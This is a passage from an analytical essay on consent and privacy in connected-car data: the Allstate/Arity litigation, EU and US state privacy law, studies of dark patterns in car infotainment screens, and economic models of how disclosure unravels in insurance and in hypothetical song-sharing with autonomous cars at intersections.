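The Texas case has stalled over whether it belongs in a Texas court. In April 2025, a judge dismissed Allstate and its subsidiary Arity 875 from the case because neither is headquartered or incorporated in Texas, according to MLex's *Texas court lacks jurisdiction over Allstate, subsidiary, judge says* (2025). The law firm Daniel Stark describes Allstate as still an active defendant. Both accounts could be right, because Technology Law's *Texas AG Ken Paxton Takes Action Against Allstate* lists three Allstate companies and three Arity companies as defendants.

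The latest reported step in the appeal was a hearing about jurisdiction on 21 May 2026. The justices seemed divided, according to Bloomberg Law's *Allstate Defense to Paxton App Tracking Suit Splits Texas Court* (2026), though the chief justice suggested that the state could sue Arity 875 in Texas.

A separate federal case in Illinois, which combines 15 private lawsuits, has made more progress. On 3 March 2026, Judge Jeremy Daniel let the drivers continue with claims of wiretapping and violations of credit reporting and consumer protection law, according to the National Law Review (2026). The judge dismissed only three of their 38 claims, as Stempel reported for Reuters.

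Allstate argued that the drivers never alleged that it captured their data or that their premiums went up. The judge agreed in part. InsuranceNewsNet's *Allstate can’t delete class action over alleged secret app tracking* explains that the complaint didn't state what the drivers paid before and after the alleged use of their data. The drivers also can't sue under state law over premiums in states where Allstate had to file its rates with a regulator. But the judge kept the claims that could bring statutory damages, which are amounts set by law that people can receive without proving how much money they lost.

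Those damages could matter a great deal in cases like this, because even a driver who knows that a broker sold their data may have no way to find out what premium they would have paid without the sale. Premiums can also rise because of inflation, a new address or a change in the insurer's formula.

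## Do consent screens in cars give people a real choice?

Allstate says that people who shared driving data through phone apps explicitly opted in. Most schemes for sharing driving or listening data rely on a similar claim, which is convincing only if people understood the request and could reasonably have refused. Some screens offer no way to refuse, and on one Honda screen, turning off data sharing also turns off automatic crash alerts, as MohajerAnsari, Aideyan and colleagues (2026) found in *User Perceptions of Deceptive In-Vehicle Infotainment User Interfaces*. Better screens would help, but passengers and later owners may never see them.

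### What European law asks of consent

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and as easy to withdraw as to give. The table applies these tests to a driver deciding whether to send the current song to nearby autonomous cars.

| Test | What it would mean for the song |
|---|---|
| Freely given | The driver can refuse without losing an unrelated feature, such as navigation |
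| Specific | Agreeing to help other cars predict traffic doesn't also permit advertising |
| Informed | The driver learns who will receive the song, and why, before deciding |
| Unambiguous | The driver actively says yes, and a box that the company ticked in advance doesn't count |
| Easy to withdraw | If one tap turns sharing on, turning it off doesn't require a phone call |

The European Data Protection Board says that a company can't bundle this consent into the contract to buy or lease a car. It also recommends naming all the recipients of the data in the short first part of a privacy notice, where drivers are most likely to see them. If drivers don't know that a company is processing their data, the company can't rely on their consent.

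A second law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects information stored on people's devices. The Board treats a connected car as a device, just like a computer or smartphone, so a company generally needs consent before reading data from it. One exception covers data that a company strictly needs to provide an online service the user has explicitly requested, such as GPS navigation. This exception might apply to a song-sharing service the driver signed up for, but it wouldn't apply to an autonomous-car company that read the song purely for its own benefit.

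Consent isn't the only legal ground for using personal data. The European Data Protection Board accepts a contract as the basis for usage-based insurance, according to Telematics Wire's *EDPB issues guidelines on Connected Cars*. This makes sense because an insurer can't price a policy on someone's driving without measuring it. The Board says the insurer may move drivers back to the contract's standard terms if they later stop the data collection. So losing a personalised discount is different from losing an unrelated feature.

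The European Commission has proposed amending both laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data and still have to negotiate the final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Their position would also change the rules on online tracking (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The existing tests apply until a new law takes effect.

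### What the Data Act adds

The EU's Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, according to the law firm CMS (2025). The European Commission's *Guidance on vehicle data* (2025) explains that the Act lets users get the data their car generates and have the carmaker send it to a company they choose. This data includes speed, brake pressure, steering angle, location and trip summaries.

The Data Act doesn't cover conclusions that a company draws from this data through complex processing, such as a driving score. A driver could use the Act to find out how hard they braked last Friday, but not to demand the resulting score. They might still get the score through the GDPR's right of access. The Data Act's introductory text also excludes data generated by playing content, so it probably doesn't cover a list of the songs a driver played.

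An insurer can receive driving data under the Act when a customer asks the carmaker to send it. General Motors' privacy policy had made the company's own data sharing sound as if it worked this way. The Act also forbids carmakers from using manipulative interfaces to obstruct these requests from customers.

This law is in some tension with privacy. If a car processes its speed readings internally and deletes them immediately, the carmaker doesn't have to provide them. Deleting them protects the driver but also stops a rival repair shop or insurer from using the data. The European Commission encourages carmakers to consider these other businesses when deciding whether to make speed and location data retrievable.

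### Is a guess about mood health data?

The GDPR has stricter rules for health data, including data about mental health, and explicit consent is one of the few grounds for using it. A record that a driver is playing a sad song probably isn't health data, because sadness isn't an illness, but a system that searched months of listening for signs of depression would probably be processing health data.

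In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules also cover data that reveals something sensitive only indirectly. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the court said these rules apply whether or not the information is correct. So a company couldn't avoid them by pointing out that its predictions of depression, like Li and Ren's, were barely better than guessing the average.

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data comes from measuring someone's body or behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of walking. A song title isn't biometric data, so a system that guessed a driver's mood from the title alone would probably fall outside the definition.

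The Commission made a similar distinction in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited uses of AI. Under the Act, emotion recognition includes judging someone's emotions from how they type, but not from what they write. By the same logic, inferring anger from how a driver presses the pedals might count. The definition also includes intentions, so read literally, it could cover a system that watches a driver's head and hands to predict the next turn. Detecting tiredness doesn't count, since the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

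Under the EU's AI Act, companies that use emotion recognition have to tell the people exposed to it, and employers can't use it on workers except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also classes it as high-risk, which adds duties such as risk management. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament adopted a deal to delay the high-risk duties for this group of systems until 2 December 2027, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The Council still had to approve the deal formally.

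A company that inferred sadness from a driver's face would therefore have duties that it could avoid by inferring it from a playlist instead. The driver might object just as much to either inference.

### How US states differ

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about 20 states have broad privacy laws. Most of these laws let companies sell ordinary personal data until the person opts out, but require consent to use sensitive data, which often includes precise location. The table shows some of the differences.

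| State | Main rule | Can a company sell the data if the driver agrees? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Companies need consent to use precise location | Yes |
| California | People can opt out of sales and limit the use of precise location | Yes, and it can sell without agreement until the driver opts out |
| Maryland | Companies may collect precise location only if a requested service strictly needs it | No |
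| Oregon | Since January 2026, companies may not sell precise location | No |
| Washington (health data) | Companies need consent to collect more than a requested service needs | Yes, with a separate signed authorisation |

Washington's law covers health information that a company infers from other data, so it might apply to a prediction of depression based on the music someone plays. In 2025, Oregon extended its privacy law to carmakers of any size. But many state privacy laws exempt insurers, so a rule that binds the carmaker may not apply once an insurer has the data.

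California and several other states don't count agreement as consent if a company obtains it through a *dark pattern*, an interface design that steers people towards a choice that serves the company. In March 2025, California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because refusing advertising cookies on its website took two steps and accepting them took only one. Someone who dislikes the software in their car can't replace it as easily as they can leave a website.

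### How common are dark patterns in cars?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues, most of them at Clemson University, published a study of car screens in November 2026. They used emulators to run the display software from Honda, Volvo, Polestar and GMC (a General Motors brand) on ordinary computers. Twenty-six people with backgrounds in privacy, security or interface design explored the software freely and reported anything that looked manipulative. The researchers excluded screens that were merely clumsy, keeping a report only if the design made it harder to protect privacy and easier for the company to collect data or keep the customer.

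They ended up with 65 observations of 17 types of dark pattern. The table shows some of the most common.

| Type | What it means | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Preselection | The company has already chosen an option for the user | 13 |
| Forced consent | The only way to continue is to accept | 12 |
| "Privacy Zuckering" | The design tricks people into sharing more than they intended | 6 |
| Confirmshaming | The wording makes people feel foolish or guilty for refusing | 5 |
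| Bundling | One choice covers several unrelated things | 4 |
| Roach motel | Joining is easy, but leaving is hard | 4 |

The count of 65 manipulative screens overstates how many different ones the study found. The totals match the number of people who reported each type in each interface, so if nine people noticed the same Honda screen, it could count nine times. Counting each type once per manufacturer leaves 36.

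Honda accounted for 34 of the 65 observations, but 18 people examined its software and six examined GMC's. That is about 1.9 observations per person for Honda and 2.2 for GMC, so the totals don't show that Honda's screens were worse.

The participants also missed some dark patterns. Nobody reported confirmshaming in GMC's software, and the only report of "sneaking", or hiding information that people need, was for Honda. Yet the researchers later filmed examples of both from GMC, Honda and Volvo. Five of the 26 participants found no dark patterns, despite their training.

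The software may also be out of date. The researchers obtained the emulators in April 2025, but Android build numbers, which normally contain a date, suggest that Volvo's software was from 2022 and Polestar's from 2020. The researchers compared the GMC and Honda emulators with a 2022 Yukon and a 2023 Accord and found no fundamental differences. The study is good evidence that dark patterns exist in car software, but it can't show how common they are in new cars.

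### The Honda screen

Honda's screen has two buttons, one to enable data sharing and one to disable it. Honda displays a warning that disabling it will stop all data communication from the vehicle, including Automatic Collision Notification, vehicle notifications and other connected services. Drivers who want more detailed control have to download Honda's phone app.

The warning is useful because a car that can't transmit data can't report a crash, and a driver who turned off data sharing without knowing this could be in danger. But the screen has one switch for very different kinds of data. A crash alert needs to send information after a collision, not a record of every trip. A driver who objects only to routine data collection must give up the alert, look for a better option in the app, or accept all the data collection.

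Under the European tests, it would be hard to call this choice free or specific. The EU's eCall system shows one way to separate the two kinds of data. New car models have had to include it since 2018, and it contacts the emergency number 112 after a serious crash. EU law forbids eCall from constantly tracking the car in normal use, so drivers don't have to accept tracking to get emergency help.

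Honda isn't the only company to have linked safety features to data sharing. The FTC alleged that General Motors' OnStar enrolment screen warned customers that declining the terms would deactivate automatic crash response.

### Do people notice the manipulation?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues next showed 100 people short videos of five dark patterns. Each person saw one randomly chosen manufacturer's version of each pattern and rated it on 11 seven-point scales. People felt much less in control with Honda's version of bundling (an average score of 3.33) than with GMC's (4.97), so the same kind of dark pattern can feel very different depending on its design.

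That was the clearest difference between manufacturers. The researchers made 110 such comparisons. At their threshold, about three would look significant by chance even if the manufacturers' versions were equally good (110 × 0.025 = 2.75), so some of the smaller differences could easily be flukes.

Forced consent provoked the most negative reactions overall. People disliked sneaking and Privacy Zuckering less, and the researchers conclude that subtle patterns are harder to resist because they arouse less suspicion. But people rated those two patterns as the most likely to make them share something by accident, so they seem to have noticed the risk.

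In the last part of the study, another 49 people rated seven clips of car screens and seven of websites, took a short tutorial on dark patterns, and then rated the same clips again. Before the tutorial, they rated the car screens more favourably than the websites on ten of the 11 scales. Afterwards, they rated cars clearly higher only on how competent the company seemed, and rated websites better on avoiding accidental sharing. Cars' fairness rating fell by 1.28 points. People still had more trouble identifying the type of dark pattern in cars than on websites.

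Every clip contained a dark pattern, so the study can't show whether people learned to distinguish manipulative screens from fair ones or just became more suspicious. No comparison group rated the clips twice without the tutorial. Participants only watched videos, so they never had to choose between their privacy and a feature they wanted. In the 100-person study, 82% of those who answered said they would read consent screens more carefully, but nobody checked whether they did.

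### Why do drivers accept?

For *Normalized Surveillance in the Datafied Car*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 US drivers of cars with driver-assistance features, including 12 Tesla drivers. Only three expressed specific privacy concerns about their cars. Most drivers compared the car with phones and websites that already collected their data. One said he could stop sharing his location on his phone but not in his car, yet this didn't worry him.

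Some drivers had little choice. To use Full Self-Driving Beta, a test version of Tesla's driver-assistance software, they had to allow monitoring by a camera inside the car. One driver called this requirement "non-negotiable".

Perry and Ammari describe these attitudes as "digital resignation", meaning that people want control over their data but don't believe they can have it. But one driver said the benefits outweighed the negatives "by far", and the researchers acknowledge that some participants may have made an informed choice. Resignation is hard to distinguish from satisfaction when both lead people to tap "accept". People who buy a Tesla and volunteer to test its software are probably more comfortable with data collection than most drivers.

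Seeing the data might change some people's minds. Only one participant, who lived in California, managed to get her car's logs. They recorded her speed every second and each time a door opened, and she was surprised by the detail. Even so, she struggled to name a specific harm.

Li, Yu and Yang (2026) interviewed 18 people aged 22 to 34 for *Privacy Perceptions in Sensor-Powered Smart Vehicle Cabins*. Most had driven in China and Canada. Many hesitated to turn off sensors because they didn't know what else would stop working, which Honda at least explains in its warning. Participants were more cautious about cameras and microphones than about heart rate or breathing data, which most didn't know could reveal health conditions. People can therefore willingly agree to share data and still misjudge what it reveals.

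Participants also saw benefits. One was happy for her insurer to collect driving data because she considered herself a responsible driver, and compared the sensors to colleagues vouching for her. Another, who drove for a ride-hailing company, had refused a passenger's request to make an illegal U-turn. The passenger complained about arriving late, and an audio recording saved the driver from a penalty.

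### People who never see the screen

The person who sets up a car can't give valid consent for everyone who later travels in it. If a passenger chose the song at the intersection, the car would share the passenger's choice based only on the driver's consent.

One woman, who shared a car with a roommate, told Li and colleagues she worried that he could access recordings from its camera or microphone. Another, who drove a company car, sometimes sang or made personal calls in it during lunch and didn't want her employer to know. A third participant often found previous renters' phones listed in rental cars' Bluetooth settings, sometimes under the renters' real names.

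Social pressure can make it harder for passengers to object. Some participants were uncomfortable with a car's sensors but rode in it anyway because their companions didn't mind. Others wore face masks or avoided sensitive conversations. One driver recalled a passenger who noticed the camera and asked if he was being monitored. The driver didn't know, but reassured him anyway.

Participants often assumed that the data belonged to the car's owner. Owners felt responsible for protecting their passengers' privacy, while people in borrowed cars thought they should ask the owner for access to their own data. The Data Act partly matches this assumption by giving rights to people who own, lease or rent the car, so a passenger would have to rely on the GDPR. Several participants were surprised to learn that carmakers could also access the data, so trusting the owner may give passengers false reassurance.

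The European Data Protection Board suggests separate profiles that store each driver's privacy settings, a simple delete button, and a light inside the car that shows when it is collecting data such as location. It also says that when a car is sold, personal data that the company no longer needs should be deleted. These measures would help some people more than others. A profile protects a regular driver but not somebody in the back seat, and a light shows passengers that the car is collecting data but gives them no way to refuse. A second owner needs a new consent screen, because the first owner's agreement doesn't apply to them.

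### Can better screens solve the problem?

In a 2013 article on what he called the "consent dilemma", the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that even well-informed people can't protect their privacy through individual choices alone. Too many companies collect data for anyone to assess them all. Harm often comes from combining pieces of data that seemed harmless separately, and it may appear only years later. One song reveals little, for example, but a driver can't judge the risk of sharing it without knowing whether a company will combine it with thousands of others.

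Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, argue that a privacy notice short enough to understand leaves out details that matter, because including them would make it too long to read. They contrast this with medicine, where patients can reasonably agree to an operation without understanding every detail because laws and professional standards already limit what the surgeon may do.

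Supporters of better design can reply that most companies haven't yet tried to offer a fair choice. Honda could put a separate switch for crash alerts on the same screen. Carmakers could turn off non-essential sharing by default and make refusing as easy as accepting. People reacted very differently to Honda's and GMC's versions of bundling, which suggests that such details matter.

Better design could also reduce the number of decisions. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the Commission's proposed reform, which would let people save their cookie preferences once in their browser. A similar setting in a car could send every company the driver's choice about sharing music or braking data. That would partly address Solove's concern about the number of companies, but the driver would have to choose without knowing what each company planned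 to do with the data.

Defaults don't remove the difficulty either, because many people never change them. If sharing is off by default, some people who would gladly share won't turn it on, and others may miss out on safer or smoother traffic. If it is on by default, under European law a company can't treat a driver's failure to turn it off as consent.

Consent is especially difficult when cars share songs at intersections, because drivers cannot safely read a consent screen while approaching an intersection. They would have to consent earlier, before anyone knew which vehicles would receive the song. Their permission would have to be broad enough to cover any recipient, but European law requires consent to be specific.

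A law could make that broad permission safer by requiring every receiving car to use the song only to predict the crossing and then delete it. The driver would have to understand only one use and could rely on the law, much as a patient relies on the rules that bind a surgeon. Solove warns that stricter privacy laws can take away choices that people have good reasons to make. Limiting only later uses of the song would avoid much of this problem because drivers could still choose to share it.

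## Who gains and who loses when only some people share?

A driver who freely agrees to share data can change how companies and cars treat people who don't. If careful drivers send an insurer their braking records, the insurer can reasonably suspect that its other customers are riskier and charge them more. At an intersection, a driver who keeps their music private could have to wait for cars that used to let them go first. Neither outcome is inevitable. Customers who refused monitoring at the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied paid no more than before.

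### How silence becomes expensive

*Unraveling Privacy*, by the law professor Peppet (2011), explains unravelling with a crate of oranges. The buyer can't open the crate but knows it holds at most 100 oranges, and the law punishes sellers who lie about the number. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because the buyer would otherwise assume there are fewer. The seller with 99 then has the same reason to disclose the number, and so on down to the seller with one. Peppet credits the economists Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman, who developed the argument independently and published it in 1981.

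The same thing can happen with drivers. Suppose five drivers have expected claims of $200, $400, $600, $800 and $1,000 a year. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges each of them the average, $600 (ignoring overheads and profit). It then offers to charge anyone who shares their driving data only their own expected claims.

If sharing is free, the $200 driver accepts and saves $400. The other four now cost $700 on average, so the insurer raises their price to $700, and the $400 driver can save $300 by sharing. That raises the price to $800. The $600 driver had nothing to gain at the original price but now saves $200 by sharing. The price then rises to $900, and the $800 driver shares too. Only the $1,000 driver doesn't share, and the insurer can work out that driver's risk exactly.

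Now suppose each driver dislikes sharing as much as losing $250. The first two drivers still share, because they save $400 and $300. The $600 driver would save only $200, so that driver doesn't share and the process stops.

| Expected claims | Price before the offer | Price if sharing is free | Price if sharing feels like losing $250 | Overall change, counting the $250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $600 | $200 | $200 (shares) | +$150 |
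| $400 | $600 | $400 | $400 (shares) | −$50 |
| $600 | $600 | $600 | $800 | −$200 |
| $800 | $600 | $800 | $800 | −$200 |
| $1,000 | $600 | $1,000 | $800 | −$200 |

The $400 driver ends up worse off than before the offer but still agrees to share, because sharing costs this driver $650 in total and not sharing would cost $700. The insurer collects $3,000 with or without the offer, so the five drivers together lose $500, which is the harm to the two sharers from being monitored.

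This calculation assumes that monitoring doesn't make anyone drive more safely. If monitoring cut sharers' claims by 30%, as Jin and Vasserman estimate, and sharers kept the savings, all five drivers would end up sharing. Claims would fall by $900, but the drivers' dislike of sharing would total $1,250, leaving them $350 worse off as a group. If each driver's dislike of sharing amounted to only $100, the group would be $400 better off. Neither result includes the suffering that accidents cause beyond the insurance claims.

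### Why unravelling stopped at a real insurer

Unravelling stopped at Jin and Vasserman's insurer partly because the average driver disliked monitoring more than the discounts were worth.

The people who refused also weren't much riskier than the average customer. If 15% of customers accept monitoring and are 22% safer than the rest, the remaining customers cost only about 3% more to insure than the average customer. By contrast, the two sharers in the example above were 40% of the group and cost 63% less than the others.

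Competition also protected the people who refused to share their data, even though customers were slow to switch. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average customer passed up $284 a year by not moving to another insurer.

Peppet describes other obstacles to unravelling. Before a US law required nutrition labels, low-fat salad dressings consistently had them and fattier ones didn't, so shoppers couldn't tell how fatty an unlabelled dressing was. Social norms can also limit unravelling. When colleges made it optional to submit scores from the SAT admissions test, Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonable scores, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. Peppet doubts that such obstacles will protect drivers much, because insurers are good at drawing conclusions about people who don't share their data. But every careful driver who refuses on principle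 makes refusal a weaker sign of bad driving, which helps everyone else who refuses.

Some companies count on unravelling. Peppet quotes an executive of a firm that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of León: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you". Peppet also asks how long it will be before refusing a monitor "amounts to an admission of bad driving habits". By 2016 the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied wasn't treating refusal that way, but few drivers had monitoring then. It might do so if most of its careful customers signed up.

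### What happens in experiments

Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, in *Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling*, tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants played workers who could pay to reveal how productive they were. Each productive worker who did so lowered the wages of those who stayed silent. Unravelling was common but less complete than the theory predicts, mainly because some of the less productive workers stayed silent when they should have revealed their productivity. Participants also revealed less when the instructions described the private information as their health.

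In *Privacy and Economics*, Benndorf reports a follow-up in which revealing cost almost nothing, and unravelling increased dramatically. The same could happen with driving data, because an app can make sharing nearly effortless. Unravelling in the follow-up was still incomplete, perhaps because a below-average worker has to foresee that the best workers will reveal, then the next best, and so on, and many people think only a step or two ahead.

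Those workers were hiding numbers that the researchers had given them. *Personal Information Disclosure under Competition for Benefits* (Ackfeld and Güth, 2019) instead used people's own answers to 12 personal questions, on subjects such as inequality and payment for organ donation. Two participants competed for the right to divide some money, and a third chose between them after seeing the answers they disclosed. People disclosed twice as much as when a random draw decided the winner. They disclosed even more when they could see how much their competitor had disclosed and revise their own choice. This further increase came from those who had disclosed least at first, and they reported feeling more pressure to disclose.

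Disclosing more improved a person's chances of being chosen, but people who disclosed more weren't more generous with the money. People can therefore face pressure to share information even if it is useless to the recipient. A driver could face the same pressure to share listening data that barely improves a car's predictions.

Some people refuse almost any offer. In another of Benndorf's experiments, about one in six participants wouldn't sell personal data to a large German company, even for €50. In *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024), 330 people, or about 5%, said they wouldn't share their data for any amount. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) found that participants would pay more for a label guaranteeing that an AI system wouldn't leak their data than they could earn by using the system. But a known risk of leaks didn't stop them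 from using it. Committed refusers slow unravelling because their refusal is little evidence of how they drive, but they may have to pay the same price as people with something to hide.

Drivers could also avoid recording their driving. In *Does imperfect data privacy stop people from collecting personal data?*, Schudy and Utikal (2017) found that people gathered less information about themselves when they had to disclose it than when it stayed private. The risk of exposure alone didn't have this effect. Heavy pressure to share could therefore discourage drivers from using apps that would help them drive better.

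### What silence means at the intersection

In the earlier intersection example, the sad half of drivers yield 80% of the time and the happy half 40%. By going first, the autonomous car gains 3 seconds if the driver yields and loses 5 if not, so with a chance *p* of yielding it should go when:

3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0, or *p* > 0.625

When nobody shares their music, *p* is 0.6 and the car waits for everyone. A sad driver who shares raises *p* to 0.8, so the car goes first. If drivers prefer not to wait, sharing makes this driver worse off. A happy driver who shares gains nothing, because the car would have waited anyway.

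So nobody has a selfish reason to be the first to share, unlike in the insurance example. But some happy drivers may share anyway, perhaps because they don't mind or because a dealer switched the feature on. Sad drivers then make up a larger proportion of those who are silent. If that proportion is *q*, the chance that a silent driver yields is:

0.8*q* + 0.4(1 − *q*) = 0.4 + 0.4*q*

This exceeds 0.625 when *q* is above 0.5625. Out of 100 drivers, 50 are sad. If they all stay silent, they make up more than 56.25% of the silent group once it has fewer than about 89 people (50 ÷ 0.5625), which happens when just over 11 of the 50 happy drivers, or about 22%, have shared.

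Beyond that point, the car goes first against every driver who doesn't share their music. This gives happy drivers who kept their music private a good reason to share it. If they all do, only sad drivers still keep their music private, and the car goes first against them whether they share or not.

The car gains very little from this switch. If 25% of happy drivers share, going first against every silent driver saves it an average of 0.025 seconds per encounter. In about a third of all encounters, the other driver doesn't yield. An operator that also counted the other drivers' lost time would have the car keep waiting.

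The 22% threshold assumes that no sad drivers share. If 20% of them did, the threshold would rise to about 38%, and if both groups shared at the same rate, the car could infer nothing from silence. Drivers can also be silent because their car is too old to send a song or because they aren't playing music. Once enough happy drivers share to pass the threshold, the car goes first against these people too, even though nobody asked them to share anything.

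### Would drivers play different music?

A sad driver could get the car to wait by playing a cheerful song. Peppet quotes the judge Richard Posner, who said that unravelling may fail if a signal is "easily faked". Song choices are very easy to fake, and the driver could even play the song with the volume at zero.

Suppose every happy driver sends a happy song and every sad driver fakes one. Half of the drivers sending happy songs are then sad, so the chance that any one of them yields is back to 0.6 and the car waits for all of them. The car saves none of the 0.70 seconds per encounter that accurate songs would have saved it. But drivers can't safely stop sending songs if the car still treats silence as a sign of sadness, so they would all give up their listening data and be treated as they were before the scheme began.

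A sad driver who actually listened to the cheerful song might also drive differently, since students in Liebman and colleagues' 2018 experiment drove faster to happy music. The fake signal could then become partly accurate, but only because the scheme had encouraged people to drive faster.

Checking for fakes would further reduce drivers' privacy. A streaming service could confirm that a song was playing on the driver's account, but not that anyone could hear it. The car would need to share its volume setting or sound from a cabin microphone to show that. The operator would need the driver's listening history to find out whether they had picked the song to influence other cars.

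Driving data is harder to fake because the most obvious way to look careful is to drive carefully. Jin and Vasserman's volunteers did this while the device was in the car.

### When other people's data reveals you

Refusing to share protects people less if a company can learn about them from someone else. A *data externality* is the effect of one person's sharing on what others can infer about another person or charge them. The consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained data through about 270,000 Facebook users who installed a personality app. According to VoxEU's *Can we have too much data*, it could infer detailed information about more than 50 million people.

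*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2019) shows that data externalities also make data cheaper. In its example, two people's data is almost perfectly correlated. If either person sells, the company learns nearly everything about the other, who then has little left to protect and will accept a very low price. Because this is true of both people, the company can buy data from both for almost nothing.

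Suppose Ana and Ben are flatmates whose driving habits have a correlation of 0.9. Full information about either is worth $100 to a company. Ana values her privacy at $50, and Ben values his at $200. If each person's data fully reveals their own habits, Ana's data also explains 81% of the variation in Ben's habits (0.9² = 0.81).

If Ana sells, Ben has only 19% of his privacy left to protect, so he will accept $38 (19% of $200). If Ben sells, Ana will accept $9.50 (19% of $50). The company can therefore pay $47.50 for information worth $200 to it, as long as each flatmate expects the other to sell. Ana and Ben lose privacy they value at $250, so the three of them together are $50 worse off than if nobody had shared.

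The result depends heavily on the correlation. If it were 0.25, Ana's sale would lower Ben's price by only about 6%. Flatmates who share a car and a commute might be very similar, but most pairs of strangers are not.

A VoxEU article by the team behind *Too Much Data* argues that people may sell their data at low prices because others have already revealed most of what they wanted to hide. Low prices would then not show that people care little about privacy, although economists often treat them as evidence of this. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) supports a different explanation. In an online experiment, people chose between disclosing personal information for an immediate reward and waiting for a later one. A response to uncertainty explained their choices better than a weakness for instant rewards did. That would also make the price of data a poor measure of its value to the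 seller, but for reasons unrelated to other people's data.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, show how little each person receives when many people share. In their model, a company buys customers' data and sells it to a firm that uses it to set prices. It pays each customer:

payment = 3/8 × (*G* with everyone's data − *G* with everyone else's data)

*G* is the share of the variation in customers' willingness to pay that the data explains. Suppose a product is equally valuable to everyone, but each person has only a rough idea of its value, so that one person's data explains half of the variation. A single customer would receive 0.19 in the model's units. With ten customers, *G* is 90.9% with everyone's data and 90% without one person's, so each receives about 0.003 and all ten together receive about 0.03, less than a single customer would receive alone.

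Data externalities can also be positive. Bergemann and colleagues give the example of location data, from which nearby drivers can learn about traffic. They find that a company may profit from data that harms people, yet fail to collect data that would benefit them because it can't make enough money from it.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between companies doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse. They suggest taxing data sales, or having an intermediary remove the part of Ana's data that reveals something about Ben before the company receives it. The second idea would work badly for traffic data, because if two cars are crawling along the same road, removing the information they have in common would remove the evidence of a traffic jam.

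### Should careful drivers subsidise careless ones?

Careful drivers have a reasonable objection to protecting people who refuse to share their data. When all five drivers in the insurance example pay $600, the safest pays $400 more than they cost to insure and the riskiest pays $400 less. The economist George Stigler, whom Peppet quotes, observed that when differences between people become harder to measure, "their treatment becomes more uniform", which moves money from low-risk people to high-risk ones. A careful driver on a low income might badly need the lower premium. Charging risky drivers what they cost to insure also gives them a reason to drive more safely or less often.

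But when only some people share, the subsidy remains, and its burden moves from the safest drivers to the $600 driver, an average driver who dislikes being monitored. This driver originally paid exactly what they cost, but pays $800 after the two safest drivers leave the group. The extra $200 helps cover the $1,000 driver.

The case for ending the subsidy is also weaker when people can't control what makes them risky, such as having to drive home from a night shift. It hardly applies in the intersection example, because sad drivers there impose no extra burden on anyone. They are more willing to yield, and the car uses this to make them wait, which rewards people for seeming unlikely to give way.

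### Rules that protect people who refuse

Rules against asking for information rarely prevent unravelling. Peppet notes that if employers can't ask job applicants whether they plan to have children, applicants with the answer employers prefer can still volunteer it. Rules against disclosing information are more effective but harder to justify. US banks are not allowed to publicise the results of their official examinations, because customers might abandon the weaker banks. Stopping careful drivers from describing their own driving would restrict speech much more.

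Peppet concludes that bans on using the information work best. A 2008 US law, for example, bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums. People can't get a discount for a good test result, so they lose nothing by keeping their results private. California's ban on using driving data to set premiums works the same way.

A milder rule would let insurers give discounts to people who share, but require that everyone else be charged what they would have paid if nobody had shared. In the five-driver example, that price is $600. Only the $200 driver would share, because the $400 driver would save $200 and lose $250. The insurer would then collect $2,600 to cover $3,000 in claims. A 30% fall in the sharer's claims would recover only $60 of the shortfall, so the insurer could afford only a much smaller discount.

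Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, proposes letting customers veto the use of other people's data in setting their own price. In Sun's model, a retailer passes one customer's data to an insurer, which then revises its beliefs about similar customers and may raise or lower their prices. The veto works better than a ban or no rule because customers can allow the use of the data if they would gain from it and refuse if they would lose. The veto would be hard to apply to car insurance because insurers base every premium on other customers' claims.

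Sun also finds that the problem disappears under perfect competition, but this result is about data on how much customers are willing to pay. Driving data shows how much they are likely to cost an insurer, and even a perfectly competitive insurer would charge more to a group it expected to make more claims.

At the intersection, the equivalent rule would require autonomous cars to treat drivers who don't share their listening data as if nobody had shared. Telling engineers not to penalise these drivers wouldn't be enough, because software that learns from experience could still learn that they yield more often. Engineers could instead train the software used for these drivers on everyone's crossings, with all the songs removed. The software would then estimate a 60% chance that the driver will yield, and the car would wait.

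Under this rule, the car would benefit only from sad drivers who chose to share, and by sharing they would be agreeing to wait. The operator could pay them, since each of those encounters saves it 1.40 seconds on average. But happy drivers could then play sad songs to collect the payment, and the car would pull out in front of people who usually don't yield.

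## How many people must share before traffic improves?

The number of people who must share depends on how the data is used. A city can learn a lot about its traffic jams from a small fraction of cars. But a crash warning sent between two cars works only if both have the equipment, so most cars need it before it covers most encounters. Sharing listening data with autonomous cars would affect few encounters while either autonomous cars or willing drivers are rare.

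### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose 15% of vehicles transmit data, which is similar to the share of customers who finished monitoring at the insurer Jin and Vasserman studied. If vehicles meet at random, both vehicles transmit in about 2% of encounters (0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225). Doubling the share to 30% would quadruple the coverage to 9%. Covering half of all encounters would take about 71% of vehicles.

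Sharing a song works differently, because the driver has to meet an autonomous car but that car doesn't have to send anything back. If *a* is the share of vehicles that are autonomous and *s* is the share of human drivers who send their music:

share of encounters that benefit = 2 × *a* × (1 − *a*) × *s*

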